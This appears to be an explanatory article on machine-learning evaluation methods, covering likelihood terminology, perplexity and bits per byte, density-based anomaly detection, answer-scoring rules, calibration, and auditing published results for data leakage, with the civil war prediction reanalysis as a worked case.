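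Using "likelihood" in two senses caused problems earlier in meteorology. In 1987 Murphy and Winkler used the word for the probability of a forecast given the weather that followed. But meteorologists who use statistics to turn forecasts into probabilities work with the probability of the weather given the forecast, and that formula supplies the likelihood in Fisher's sense. *A note on the use of the word 'likelihood' in statistics and meteorology* (Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann, 2003) urged meteorologists to drop Murphy and Winkler's meaning, mostly for convenience, since Fisher's was older and had far more users.

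The argument from convenience is stronger for machine learning, which borrows its formulas from statistics. Calling estimation "learning" only renames a familiar procedure, but calling the data model the "likelihood" uses a word that already has another meaning in the same formula, and often in the same paragraph.

Using "probability" and "likelihood" interchangeably is harmless when the writer needs only the value of p(y | θ) for one data set and one set of parameters. A program that trains a model by maximizing this number works the same way whichever word its documentation uses. Either word is also fine when a paper reports the probability that a trained language model assigns to a particular text, as long as readers don't mistake it for the probability that the model is correct. The everyday sense of "likelihood", as in "the likelihood of rain", is harmless too.

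Using "likelihood" loosely causes harm when the reader cannot tell what is fixed and what varies. "The likelihood of contamination is 90 percent" could mean that the detector flags 90 percent of contaminated questions, or that 90 percent of flagged questions are contaminated. In the example above, 27 percent of flagged questions are contaminated. Writing "the detector flags 90 percent of contaminated questions" avoids the ambiguity.

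## Using likelihood as a score: perplexity, density and answer ranking

Researchers often score a model by the probability it assigns to data outside its training set. They take the logarithm, which turns a product of many small probabilities into a sum. The result is the held-out log-likelihood, and higher is better. Its unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

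"Likelihood" is the right word when researchers use this score to compare models, because the data stay fixed while the models vary. Misreadings tend to arise when the units differ between models, or when researchers compare one model's scores for different data.

### What the score rewards

If an event happens 70 percent of the time, a model that assigns it a probability of 0.7 has an expected log-likelihood of 0.7·ln 0.7 + 0.3·ln 0.3 = −0.61 nats. A model that assigns 0.5 gets −0.69, and one that assigns 0.9 gets −0.76. The overconfident model scores worst, although it has the same accuracy as the first, since both predict that the event will happen.

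In general, if the data come from a distribution P and the model's distribution is Q, the expected score is

−H(P) − KL(P‖Q).

The entropy H(P) measures how unpredictable the data are and is the same for every model. The divergence KL(P‖Q) is the average extra log loss from using Q instead of P. It is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise, so only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

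With base-2 logarithms, the negative log-likelihood is the number of bits an ideal compression program based on the model would need to store the data.

A model with a high likelihood can still produce poor samples. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a model that uses an excellent image model 1 percent of the time and produces white noise the other 99 percent. It assigns any image at least a hundredth of the probability that the excellent model does, so its log-likelihood is lower by at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats per image. The scores of different models on small CIFAR-10 images can differ by thousands of nats, so this loss would be hard to notice. Conversely, a program that stores training images and adds imperceptible noise to them produces convincing pictures but has a very low log-likelihood on new images.

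Theis and colleagues recommend evaluating a model on the task it is meant for, but they do not conclude that log-likelihood is a bad measure. Their mixture could still fill in missing pixels well, because the visible part of a real image is far more probable under the good model than under the noise.

### Perplexity and tokenization

For language models, researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 12 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally probable tokens.

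The average depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models each give a text a total negative log-probability of 1,000 nats. They assign it the same probability, but one model's tokenizer cuts it into 400 tokens and the other's into 500. The first model has a perplexity of exp(1,000/400) = 12.2 and the second exp(1,000/500) = 7.4. The second looks much better only because its tokenizer produces more tokens.

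Perplexity can make a model look good at a language it has never seen. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes how a model's tokenizer breaks text in a new script into very small pieces, often single bytes, and the larger number of tokens lowers the perplexity.

The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. Bits per byte is the total negative log-probability in bits divided by the number of bytes in the text. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from the usual training loss:

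bits per byte = (tokens/bytes) × (average nats per token)/ln 2.

If the text in the example has 2,000 bytes, both models score 0.72. Bits per character works the same way. Both measures are meant for comparing models on the same text. They can mislead in comparisons between languages, since a Russian letter takes two bytes in the standard encoding and an English letter takes one.

Bits per byte can depend on the tokenizer, although many papers call it tokenizer-independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows this dependence in untrained models that give every token in the vocabulary the same probability. With V possible tokens, such a model uses log₂ V bits for each token, so its score is log₂ V times the number of tokens per byte. A larger vocabulary raises the first factor and lowers the second. On English web text, the product was lowest with a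 vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens. Two published tokenizers, each with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training.

The untrained models differ because most tokenizers are themselves built from data. They turn common strings into single tokens, which makes ordinary text more probable even under a uniform model. If a tokenizer instead cut text into blocks of k bytes, there would be 256ᵏ possible tokens. Each would take 8k bits to encode under a uniform model, so the score would be 8 bits per byte for every k.

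Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can have three desirable properties at once: giving the best expected score only to the true distribution, giving equal scores to systems that make the same predictions, and giving equal scores to all untrained models. Bits per byte has the first two, so it fairly measures how well a tokenizer and model together predict a text. Because it lacks the third, a difference in score between two systems may come partly from the tokenizer.

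A better score also does not always mean better performance on tasks. Schaeffer and Koyejo analyzed 85 versions of one network that were trained on the same documents with different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and task score was +0.02 on a grammar test, −0.22 and −0.28 on two programming tests, and −0.30 on GSM8K. If lower bits per byte went with better performance, these correlations would be strongly negative. The task scores varied only 1.2 to 2.4 times as much as they would between repeated runs, which limits how strong any correlation could be. The result is also weak evidence about models of very different sizes, where larger models usually do better on both measures.

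This is partly because bits per byte covers the whole text of the correct answer, including its wording. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the correct answer's text is the probability that the model gives any of the listed answers, times the probability that it picks the correct one among them. Accuracy depends only on the second factor. Across 49 trained models and four benchmarks, differences in bits per byte between tokenizers came mostly from the first factor.

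### Density for continuous data

For continuous data, such as a measured length, a model gives a density instead of a probability. A density can exceed 1, so a positive log-likelihood is not a mistake. For example, if a number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.5, its density there is 2, because 2 times the width of 0.5 gives a total probability of 1.

Density also changes with the units. Rescaling pixel values from a range of 0–256 to 0–1 spreads the same probability over a range 256 times narrower, so the density in each dimension becomes 256 times as high. This adds ln 256, about 5.5 nats, per dimension to the log-density. A CIFAR-10 color image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions, so its log-density rises by about 17,000 nats although the model is no better. The change cancels out if both models use the same units, but not if one paper reports scores on the 0–1 scale and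 another on the 0–256 scale.

Another problem arises when a continuous model is tested on whole-number data, such as stored pixel values. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over 256 narrow spikes, one at each possible pixel value. If each spike has width w, the density there is 1/(256w), which is about 3.9 when w is 0.001 and 3,900 when w is 0.000001. By narrowing the spikes, the model can raise its score without limit, even on test images, when all it has learned is that pixels are whole numbers.

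Theis and colleagues explain why adding random noise prevents this. Researchers add to each pixel a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which spreads the values over the whole range. Nearly all of them then fall between the spikes, where the density is almost zero, so the spiky model scores very poorly.

The noise also makes the score easier to interpret. Let q be the model's density, x an image of whole-number pixels and u the noise. The average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, so

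average of log q(x + u) ≤ log Q(x),

where Q(x) is the total probability the model gives to all noisy versions of x. Q(x) is a real probability, so it cannot exceed 1. The noisy score is thus a conservative estimate of the log-probability of the original image.

### High density for unfamiliar images

A density model seems useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs. For instance, a medical classifier could withhold a prediction for any image that has low density under a model of its training images. This involves comparing the scores that one fixed density model gives to different data.

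Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that density can fail badly as a score for whether an input resembles the training data. They trained Glow, a model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. It averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on CIFAR-10 test images and 2.39 on photographs of house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher density, so the house numbers scored higher, by about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. A Glow model trained on pictures of clothing likewise gave higher densities to handwritten digits, and two other kinds of model behaved similarly. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images.

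Even a perfect model can behave like this. Suppose a model correctly describes 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. A particular sequence with ten tails is 3.5 billion times less probable, but the coin gives exactly ten tails 13 percent of the time because there are about 17 trillion such sequences. The output of a broken machine that always reports heads would therefore almost always get a higher likelihood under the model than flips of the real coin.

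Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, build on a formula for this effect. If P is the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data and p the model, the average log-likelihood of P minus that of Q is

KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P).

In the coin example, this is 10.5 − 0 + 0 − 32.5 = −22 nats. The broken machine's output is far from what the model predicts, which adds 10.5 nats to the gap, but it is so predictable that it still gets the higher score. Images of house numbers, with their plain backgrounds, may be predictable in the same way as the row of heads.

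One response is to flag data whose log-likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests this on groups of images. The method would catch the broken coin, but it failed for a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, because CIFAR-10 images had about the same average log-likelihood as new faces.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) raises a separate objection, specific to continuous data, that density rankings depend on the coordinates used to represent the data. Rescaling all pixels equally leaves the ranking of images unchanged, but a reversible transformation that stretches some regions of image space more than others can change it. One such transformation gives every image a density of exactly 1 without losing information, so neither low density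 nor unusual density can then identify an anomaly. Using density to detect anomalies therefore assumes that the chosen coordinates, such as pixel values, are the right ones for judging what is unusual.

Nalisnick and colleagues suggested that house numbers score well partly because their pixel values vary less. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, tested this by adding faint noise to the house numbers. The variance of the pixels rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but the densities fell below those of CIFAR-10. Variance alone therefore can't explain the effect. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, or less than two of the 256 pixel levels.)

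Lu and colleagues found that models mostly assign higher density to simpler images, even within CIFAR-10. Across four models of different kinds, the rank correlation between an image's density and its JPEG compressibility ranged from 0.58 to 0.90. They then trained three models on a single, very complex image. Two of them still ranked the test images in almost the same order as before, with simple ones at the top, so simple training images cannot be the cause of that ordering in these two models. Lu and colleagues do not settle what causes it.

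Newer models have not removed the problem. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) found that a diffusion model, the type behind many image generators, also assigned higher likelihood to house numbers when it worked on pixels. Density became useful when they applied it to features from a separate, pretrained network, though the choice of features mattered far more than the choice of score. With features from DINOv2, the average AUC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.93, about the same as for the best rival methods. With features from another network, MAE, it was 0.64, and the rivals did little better.

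Kim and Yoon's own method adds more noise to images that look less like the training data, as measured by a pretrained network. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of data sets. It worked about as well when they gave the density model only the noise and no image. All the information about the image then came from the similarity measure, so the success is not evidence that density can be used to recognize unfamiliar content. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) examines why the problem seems to be rare in tabular data.

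### Ranking answers to multiple-choice questions

Researchers often test a base model on multiple-choice questions by computing the log-probability of each answer and taking the highest-scoring answer as the model's prediction. The model stays fixed here too, but the answers vary in length.

Suppose one answer has two tokens, each with probability 0.3, and another has five tokens, each with probability 0.6. The whole answers have probabilities of 0.3² = 0.090 and 0.6⁵ = 0.078, so the short answer scores higher if we add up the log-probabilities. If we average them per token, the long answer scores higher, because 0.6 is more than 0.3.

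| Scoring rule | Calculation | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Log-probability of the whole answer | Favors short answers |
| Average per token | Sum divided by the number of tokens | Favors answers with predictable parts; depends on the tokenizer |
| Average per character | Sum divided by the number of characters | Favors answers with predictable parts |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | Sum minus the answer's log-probability without the question | Favors answers that are rare in other contexts |

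Summing an answer's token log-probabilities gives the log of its probability, while averaging them does not. The sum identifies the most probable exact text, but that may not be the answer the model favors in substance. For an untrained model that gives all tokens equal probability, the sum would always rank the answer with the fewest tokens first. Averaging can instead favor longer answers. After "the United States of", the word "America" is almost certain, so including it raises the average without making the answer more probable.

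PMI compares the answer's probability with and without the question. By Bayes's rule, p(answer | question)/p(answer) equals p(question | answer)/p(question). Since p(question) is the same for every answer, PMI in effect ranks the answers by their likelihood, p(question | answer), which leaves out how common each answer is to begin with.

The way researchers score answers can change which model looks best. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared six small Norwegian models trained on different text collections. Two reasonable setups produced largely reversed rankings. Of the 15 pairs of models, 12 changed order (a rank correlation, Kendall's τ, of −0.6), and the model that came first under one setup came last under the other.

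The length correction probably did not cause the difference. The two setups differed in five ways, and the one that divided by answer length asked for single letters, which are all equally long. The other scored the full text of each answer without listing the options. Small models often have not yet learned to answer with letters, so the letter-based ranking may be less reliable.

Qian and colleagues also compared setups that differed in only one choice, judging them by whether scores rose steadily during training, stood out from chance and ranked models consistently. For small models, averaging per character won only 55 percent of its comparisons, while the probability of the correct answer won 93 percent of its comparisons with other metrics. This is because the probability can rise gradually while accuracy stays at chance. For three larger models, the probability won only 63 percent.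 These criteria favor a steady signal, which may not be a valid measure of ability.

The length correction matters most when answers differ in length. *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, found no significant difference between raw and length-corrected accuracy when the answers had similar lengths. The correction can be incomplete. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) found that scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, still correlated with answer length after division by the number of bytes. *Punching Above Their Weight* (2026) found that averaging per character often beat averaging per token on HellaSwag, but not for every training method.

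No rule is best in every case, so researchers should choose one in advance and use it for every model. *Improving Instruct Models for Free* (2025) instead calculates scores under three rules and reports the highest. This favors whichever rule benefits most from chance, as does choosing the metric with the best result.

### Sentence probability and truth

The probability of a sentence under a language model is the probability that this exact text comes next in a given context. Whether the sentence is true is only one influence on that probability. "The Earth is flat" is probably more common than "The 1,000th prime number is 7,919", even though only the second is true.

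One reason is that the same fact can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Each wording gets only part of the probability, even if the model never names another city.

Another reason is that people do not write about things in proportion to how often they occur. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) cites a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

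Wagner and Abend also point out that different training objectives target different output probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. A model trained to imitate text should output "heads" as often as people write it in that context, which may not be 60 percent of the time. A model trained to predict the next flip correctly should always output "heads", because that maximizes accuracy. Neither output probability is meant to estimate the coin's chance of heads, so Wagner and Abend recommend asking the model to state a probability as part of its answer.

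Calibration tests check whether such confidence can be trusted. If a model is calibrated, about 80 percent of the answers to which it assigns 80 percent confidence are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct answers. The Brier score is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence and z is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

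Calibration alone does not make confidence useful. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a model can have no calibration error by always giving its overall accuracy as its confidence. If a model is right 70 percent of the time and assigns 70 percent confidence to every answer, its confidence can't be used to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score would be 0.21, while a model that assigned 100 percent to every right answer and 0 percent to every wrong one would score 0.

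The result also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated by this measure when they answered in a word or a sentence. The researchers suggest that training tends to remove gaps between confidence and accuracy. If a model were 70 percent confident on questions it got right only 60 percent of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would improve its log-likelihood, the score used in training.

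This calibration did not hold for models trained by reinforcement learning to follow instructions, or for base models that wrote out their reasoning before answering. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers rather than accurate probabilities. The proposed explanation for calibration also requires a model to predict which answer it will reach, which it may be unable to do before reasoning through the problem.

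Stated probabilities concern whether an answer is true rather than how it is worded, but they can also be inaccurate. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 leading models how confident they were and calculated their Brier scores. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that guesses at random and states confidence equal to its chance of being right.

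## Auditing a published result

An audit can start with checks that need only the paper, then move on to checks that need the code, the data and finally new examples. The table lists the steps roughly in order of effort.

| Step | Errors it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read how the paper split the data and chose its model | A split by the wrong unit, tuning on the test set, inputs from after the outcome | Anything the paper omits or misdescribes |
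| 2. Compare the score with the noise in the labels | Use of the test labels, a replaced test set | Leakage that leaves the score below the ceiling |
| 3. Compare the score with a simple baseline | An easy task, a weak rival | Leakage that helps the baseline too |
| 4. Read the code for what happens before the split | Preparation that uses test data | Errors already in the files the code loads |
| 5. Search for duplicates | Copies and near-copies across the split | Related examples that look different |
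| 6. Correct the pipeline and rerun it | How much each error added | Faults in the data that both versions share |
| 7. Test on new data | Overuse of the old test set, an unrepresentative sample | The cause of any drop in the score |

In step 1, the auditor looks for four facts: what counts as an independent example, which preparation steps came before the split, which score was used to select the final model, and when each input became available. A missing fact does not prove an error, but it helps the auditor decide which parts of the code to check.

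Step 2 uses the same ceiling as the label-noise test for agents, except that the auditor has to estimate the share of wrong labels. Papers sometimes report how often two human labelers agreed. If each labeler independently gets a share e of yes-or-no cases wrong, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². Agreement on 90 percent of cases implies that e is about 5.3 percent, so even a perfect model would match one labeler only about 94.7 percent of the time. An accuracy of 99 percent would then need an explanation, which could be leakage or a pattern in the labelers' mistakes that the model learned.

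For step 4, the auditor can start at the line that computes the reported score and trace the test data back to its source. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) treats any operation that combines rows before the split as suspect.

If the code runs, the auditor can also repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels, as in the reanalysis of the gene studies. This check doesn't detect inputs that serve as proxies for the label, because shuffling breaks their link with the labels too.

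### The civil war reanalysis

Kapoor and Narayanan audited research that predicts civil wars, a field where many believed that complex models far outperform logistic regression. According to their preprint, they started with 124 papers published between January 2016 and May 2021. Fifteen of these predicted civil war and tested their models on held-out data, and 12 of the 15 had complete code and data available. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and they were the same four that claimed a complex model beat logistic regression.

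| Paper | Complex model, reported | Complex model, corrected | Logistic regression, reported | Logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues, 2016 (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood, 2017 (AUC) | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Yu Wang, 2019 (AUC) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues, 2019 (accuracy) | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.987 | 0.972 |

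Where a paper tested several logistic regressions, the table gives the best one in each column.

Muchlinski's team filled in missing values for the training and test sets together, using a program that estimated them partly from the outcome, war or peace. The filled-in values therefore contained information about the outcome. Sharma's imputation test barely changed the score, but it used no labels and had far fewer missing values. In Muchlinski's test set, more than 95 percent of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 inputs had no values at all. The paper did not report how much was missing.

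The random forest used this leak better than logistic regression could. For peaceful years, the filled-in values of some inputs fell in a narrow range. A random forest can learn that values inside a range mean peace, but logistic regression can only raise or lower its prediction steadily as an input increases.

Kapoor and Narayanan reproduced the effect in a simulation with one input, whose average was one standard deviation higher for war than for peace. With no missing values, the best possible accuracy is Φ(0.5), or 69 percent. With 95 percent of values missing, it falls to about 51 percent. Under the faulty method, however, measured accuracy rose as more values went missing.

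Colaresi and Mahmood reused the imputed training data that Muchlinski's team had released, and so did Wang. Wang's paper criticized Muchlinski's, but neither it nor a second published critique identified the imputation error, which remained in the team's revised code. Three of the four failures therefore come from one data set, so they are not independent evidence of how common such errors are. The released file also recorded peace in 777 rows where the original source gave no outcome.

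Kaufman's team used inputs that were proxies for the outcome, such as other researchers' counts of wars in progress. The team's baseline always predicted peace and was right 86.1 percent of the time. Kapoor and Narayanan tried a stronger baseline, which predicts the previous year's outcome and was right 97.5 percent of the time. None of the corrected models beat it. Step 3 would have shown that the reported 99 percent accuracy was only 1.5 points better than this baseline, which needs no training.

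According to Kapoor and Narayanan, nobody could have caught the errors themselves by reading the papers. Finding them took the code and data.

The corrected scores have weaknesses too. The original imputation program can't fill a column with no values, so Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different one for Muchlinski's data. The replacement gave the same country different amounts of rough terrain in different years, and part of the drop to 0.64 may come from this cruder imputation. That test set also contained only 19 outbreaks of war. With so few, an AUC near 0.66 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap between 0.64 and 0.68 is not evidence that logistic regression is better.

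Wang's data contain 116 outbreaks, so they support a firmer conclusion. The complex model's lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01, and when the data were split by time, logistic regression led by 0.80 to 0.77. The reanalysis removes the evidence that complex models are much better at this task, but it does not prove that they can't be.

Sampling error was a problem in the other papers too. Nine of the 12 gave no significance test or measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One, by Blair and Sambanis, had only 11 outbreaks in its test set. It reported an AUC of 0.85, for which Kapoor and Narayanan calculated a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.66 to 0.95.

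### Honest error, incentives and misconduct

The civil war errors look like honest mistakes, since the researchers shared the material that exposed them. On Princeton University's page about the project, Kapoor and Narayanan write that they do not see such failures as signs of carelessness. Narayanan admits to several in his own earlier work.

Incentives can inflate scores even when every number in a paper is accurate. *The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues) compares errors in psychology and machine learning. Psychologists have a reason to try analyses until one gives a statistically significant result, and machine learning researchers have a reason to try comparisons until their method comes first, because those results get published. Researchers in both fields may filter data after seeing results and leave out failed analyses, and they can do this without realizing that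 it is improper.

Hullman and colleagues also argue that benchmark claims are unusually hard to refute. Few benchmarks define their population precisely enough for anyone to draw a second sample, so if a model scores lower on new images, its creators can say the images came from a different population.

Misconduct requires intent, as when a researcher invents results or knowingly breaks a rule. An audit of the code rarely establishes intent, because the code does not record what a researcher knew or which runs they deleted. Checking that records agree can also miss errors that the records share. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) tested a program that compares a report's numbers with the results file and run log. It flagged all 49 inconsistent reports but none of the 25 in which all three records contained the same wrong result. A language model flagged 23 of those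 25. Dong designed the system he tested, and the faults were planted.

### Info sheets, checklists and shared materials

Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a model info sheet with each scientific claim based on machine learning. By answering its 21 questions, the researcher argues that the test set did not influence the model, that every input is legitimate, and that the test examples represent the population the claim is about.

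Kapoor and Narayanan tried the sheet on the four faulty civil war papers and concluded that it would have exposed every leak. This is weak evidence, because they wrote the questions and already knew the errors. Someone unaware of a mistake might answer wrongly in good faith. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that wrong answers could give reviewers false assurance, and that nobody can verify the answers without the code and data.

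The REFORMS checklist is meant for researchers planning a study as well as for referees and journals. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) based it on a consensus of 19 researchers from several fields. Their agreement is a reason to think its questions are sensible, but it does not show whether using the checklist improves papers.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a 2017 review that linked a checklist to better reporting in preclinical biomedical research. The link may not be causal, and a well-reported study can still be wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan also find that existing checklists, including those used at machine learning conferences, do not adequately address leakage.

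If a third party keeps the test set hidden, researchers can't use its labels in training or data preparation. The Kaggle study found little overfitting in 120 competitions, which is encouraging, but it had no comparison group without hidden tests. A hidden test doesn't help if the organizer's data include a proxy for the label. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend hidden tests where possible, but warn that they can lead a field to pursue a single accuracy figure and neglect other goals.

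The civil war audit is direct evidence that released code and data help others find errors. All four leaks were found using released materials, while the three papers without complete materials were not examined. But release alone did not prevent errors, and two later papers reused a released file that contained the leak.

### Preregistration

A researcher who preregisters a study publishes a dated plan before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to machine learning with two short forms. Before training, the researcher completes the first form, stating the question, outcome, inputs, data split, metrics and baselines. The researcher completes the second before opening the test set.

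The first form makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever question gives the best result, which a clean test set cannot prevent. In a social media example from Hofman and colleagues, a model that predicted whether a post would be shared at least ten times was almost 100 percent accurate, mainly because few posts are shared that often. Another model predicted the number of shares and explained only about 35 percent of the variance in that number. A researcher who tried both could publish the first result and omit the second.

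Hofman and colleagues tested the forms by having machine learning researchers use them in a practice exercise and then interviewing them. Several of the researchers might have produced biased estimates without the protocol, but such interviews can't measure how much bias it prevents.

Preregistration is hard to enforce when the data already exist, since a researcher could run the analysis first and register it afterward. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes an attempt to enforce a plan with software. The researchers later found no evidence that their checking script had ever run.

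In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument register their analysis, then run it on the next suitable model to be released. Because that model doesn't exist yet when they register, they can't tune their prompts on it.

They tested 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, the models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. In the other, they judged which of two consecutive days' food had fewer calories, although the second day was lower only about half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model in 73.9 percent of cases for the review task and 72.7 percent for the food task. In the preregistered test, six of seven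 false effects disappeared.

The food result is weak evidence on whether slanted prompts stop working on new models. The experiment used 100 pairs of days and counted an effect if a model chose the second day at least 53 percent of the time. A model choosing at random would meet that threshold 31 percent of the time, so 69 percent of effects due to chance would disappear in an independent second test, close to the observed 72.7 percent. The protocol is still useful for exposing lucky results, though more than a quarter of the false effects survived in each task.

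### Automatic leakage detectors

Yang and colleagues built a program that applies their rule about rows to Python notebooks, which mix code with its output. It looks for preparation that uses test data, overlap between training and test sets, and repeated use of one test set. In 94 hand-labeled notebooks, 40 of its 41 warnings were right (97.6 percent), and it found 40 of the 59 known problems (67.8 percent). The 67.8 percent figure may be too high because the researchers rechecked their labels only where its results differed from the labels, so any problem missed by both would not be counted.

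The program flagged 29.6 percent of 107,603 notebooks on GitHub, and 16.2 percent of the tutorials among them. These figures do not estimate how many published scores are inflated, because many of the notebooks are not research and some common faults, such as scaling the data before splitting it, usually change the score very little.

The detector would have missed most of the civil war errors. Two of the papers used a data file that already contained the leak, and Kaufman's paper used variables that stood in for the outcome, which the detector does not detect. It also misses train-test splits that ignore links between rows. Yang and colleagues did not study whether researchers act on the warnings.

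Newer tools have not clearly solved these problems. *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds Yang's analysis to a code editor. Its users were satisfied, but the developers did not test its accuracy separately. *scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) uses a small language model to check code against a list of known mistakes. On Kaggle notebooks, it found every labeled case of leakage in data preparation, but only 65 percent of its warnings were correct. On code from published papers, another language model judged 54 to 62 percent of the warnings correct.

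Dong's results show how much a language model's warnings can depend on its instructions. The model flagged 87.7 percent of faulty programs and 68.7 percent of correct ones over eight readings when it was given a whole research problem as the task. When the instructions focused on the one step each program was meant to perform, the rates fell to 72.8 and 36.0 percent. Some programs that counted as correct may have had faults that the tests missed.

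### Audit trails for leaderboards

In November 2026, Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposed a rule for published rankings: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Each score would come with:

- the results of a manual review of the benchmark, including what the reviewers removed
- any requirements that the tests enforce but the task descriptions omit
- the steps taken against leakage, and the uncertainty that remains
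- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark

Ganhotra would apply the same standard to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1 percent for GPT-5.5 on a private programming test without disclosing what the test contained.

The main case is OpenAI's switch from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro. Ganhotra reports that OpenAI stopped recommending Pro in July 2026, after an audit found that about 30 percent of the tasks in Pro's public part were broken. OpenAI published the overall finding but did not say which tasks were broken, so outsiders could not recalculate scores with those tasks removed.

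Ganhotra offers an argument but no trial, so no one has yet measured how audit trails affect scores or buyers' decisions. If a test's hidden requirements are published, later models may train on them. A benchmark's owner could instead give the requirements to independent auditors, or wait to publish them until the test is retired.

Language models could make the reviews cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) compared the models' findings with 24 faults that experts had corrected in a biology benchmark. Five models together identified 20 of the faults exactly, and the best single model identified 13. These figures do not include false alarms, which people would still have to sort out.

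### Strict rules and exploratory work

One objection to these rules is that they slow exploratory research. At the start of a project, a researcher may not know which outcome can be predicted or which metric makes sense. A plan written too early may commit them to a poor choice, and filling out forms takes time away from trying ideas.

The usual reply is that the rules apply to claims, not to exploration. *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (2022) points out that preregistration allows further exploratory analyses and only separates them from the planned ones. Hofman and colleagues expect researchers to examine their data before completing the first form, as long as they do not yet study how the inputs relate to the outcome. They may count missing values, for example, which would have revealed the gaps in Muchlinski's test set. After that, researchers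 can try any number of models on the training and validation sets and publish a promising result as exploratory.

This reply works less well when data are scarce. An image researcher can often collect a new test set to confirm an exploratory finding, but a researcher who has already studied every recorded civil war may have to wait years for enough new wars to do the same.
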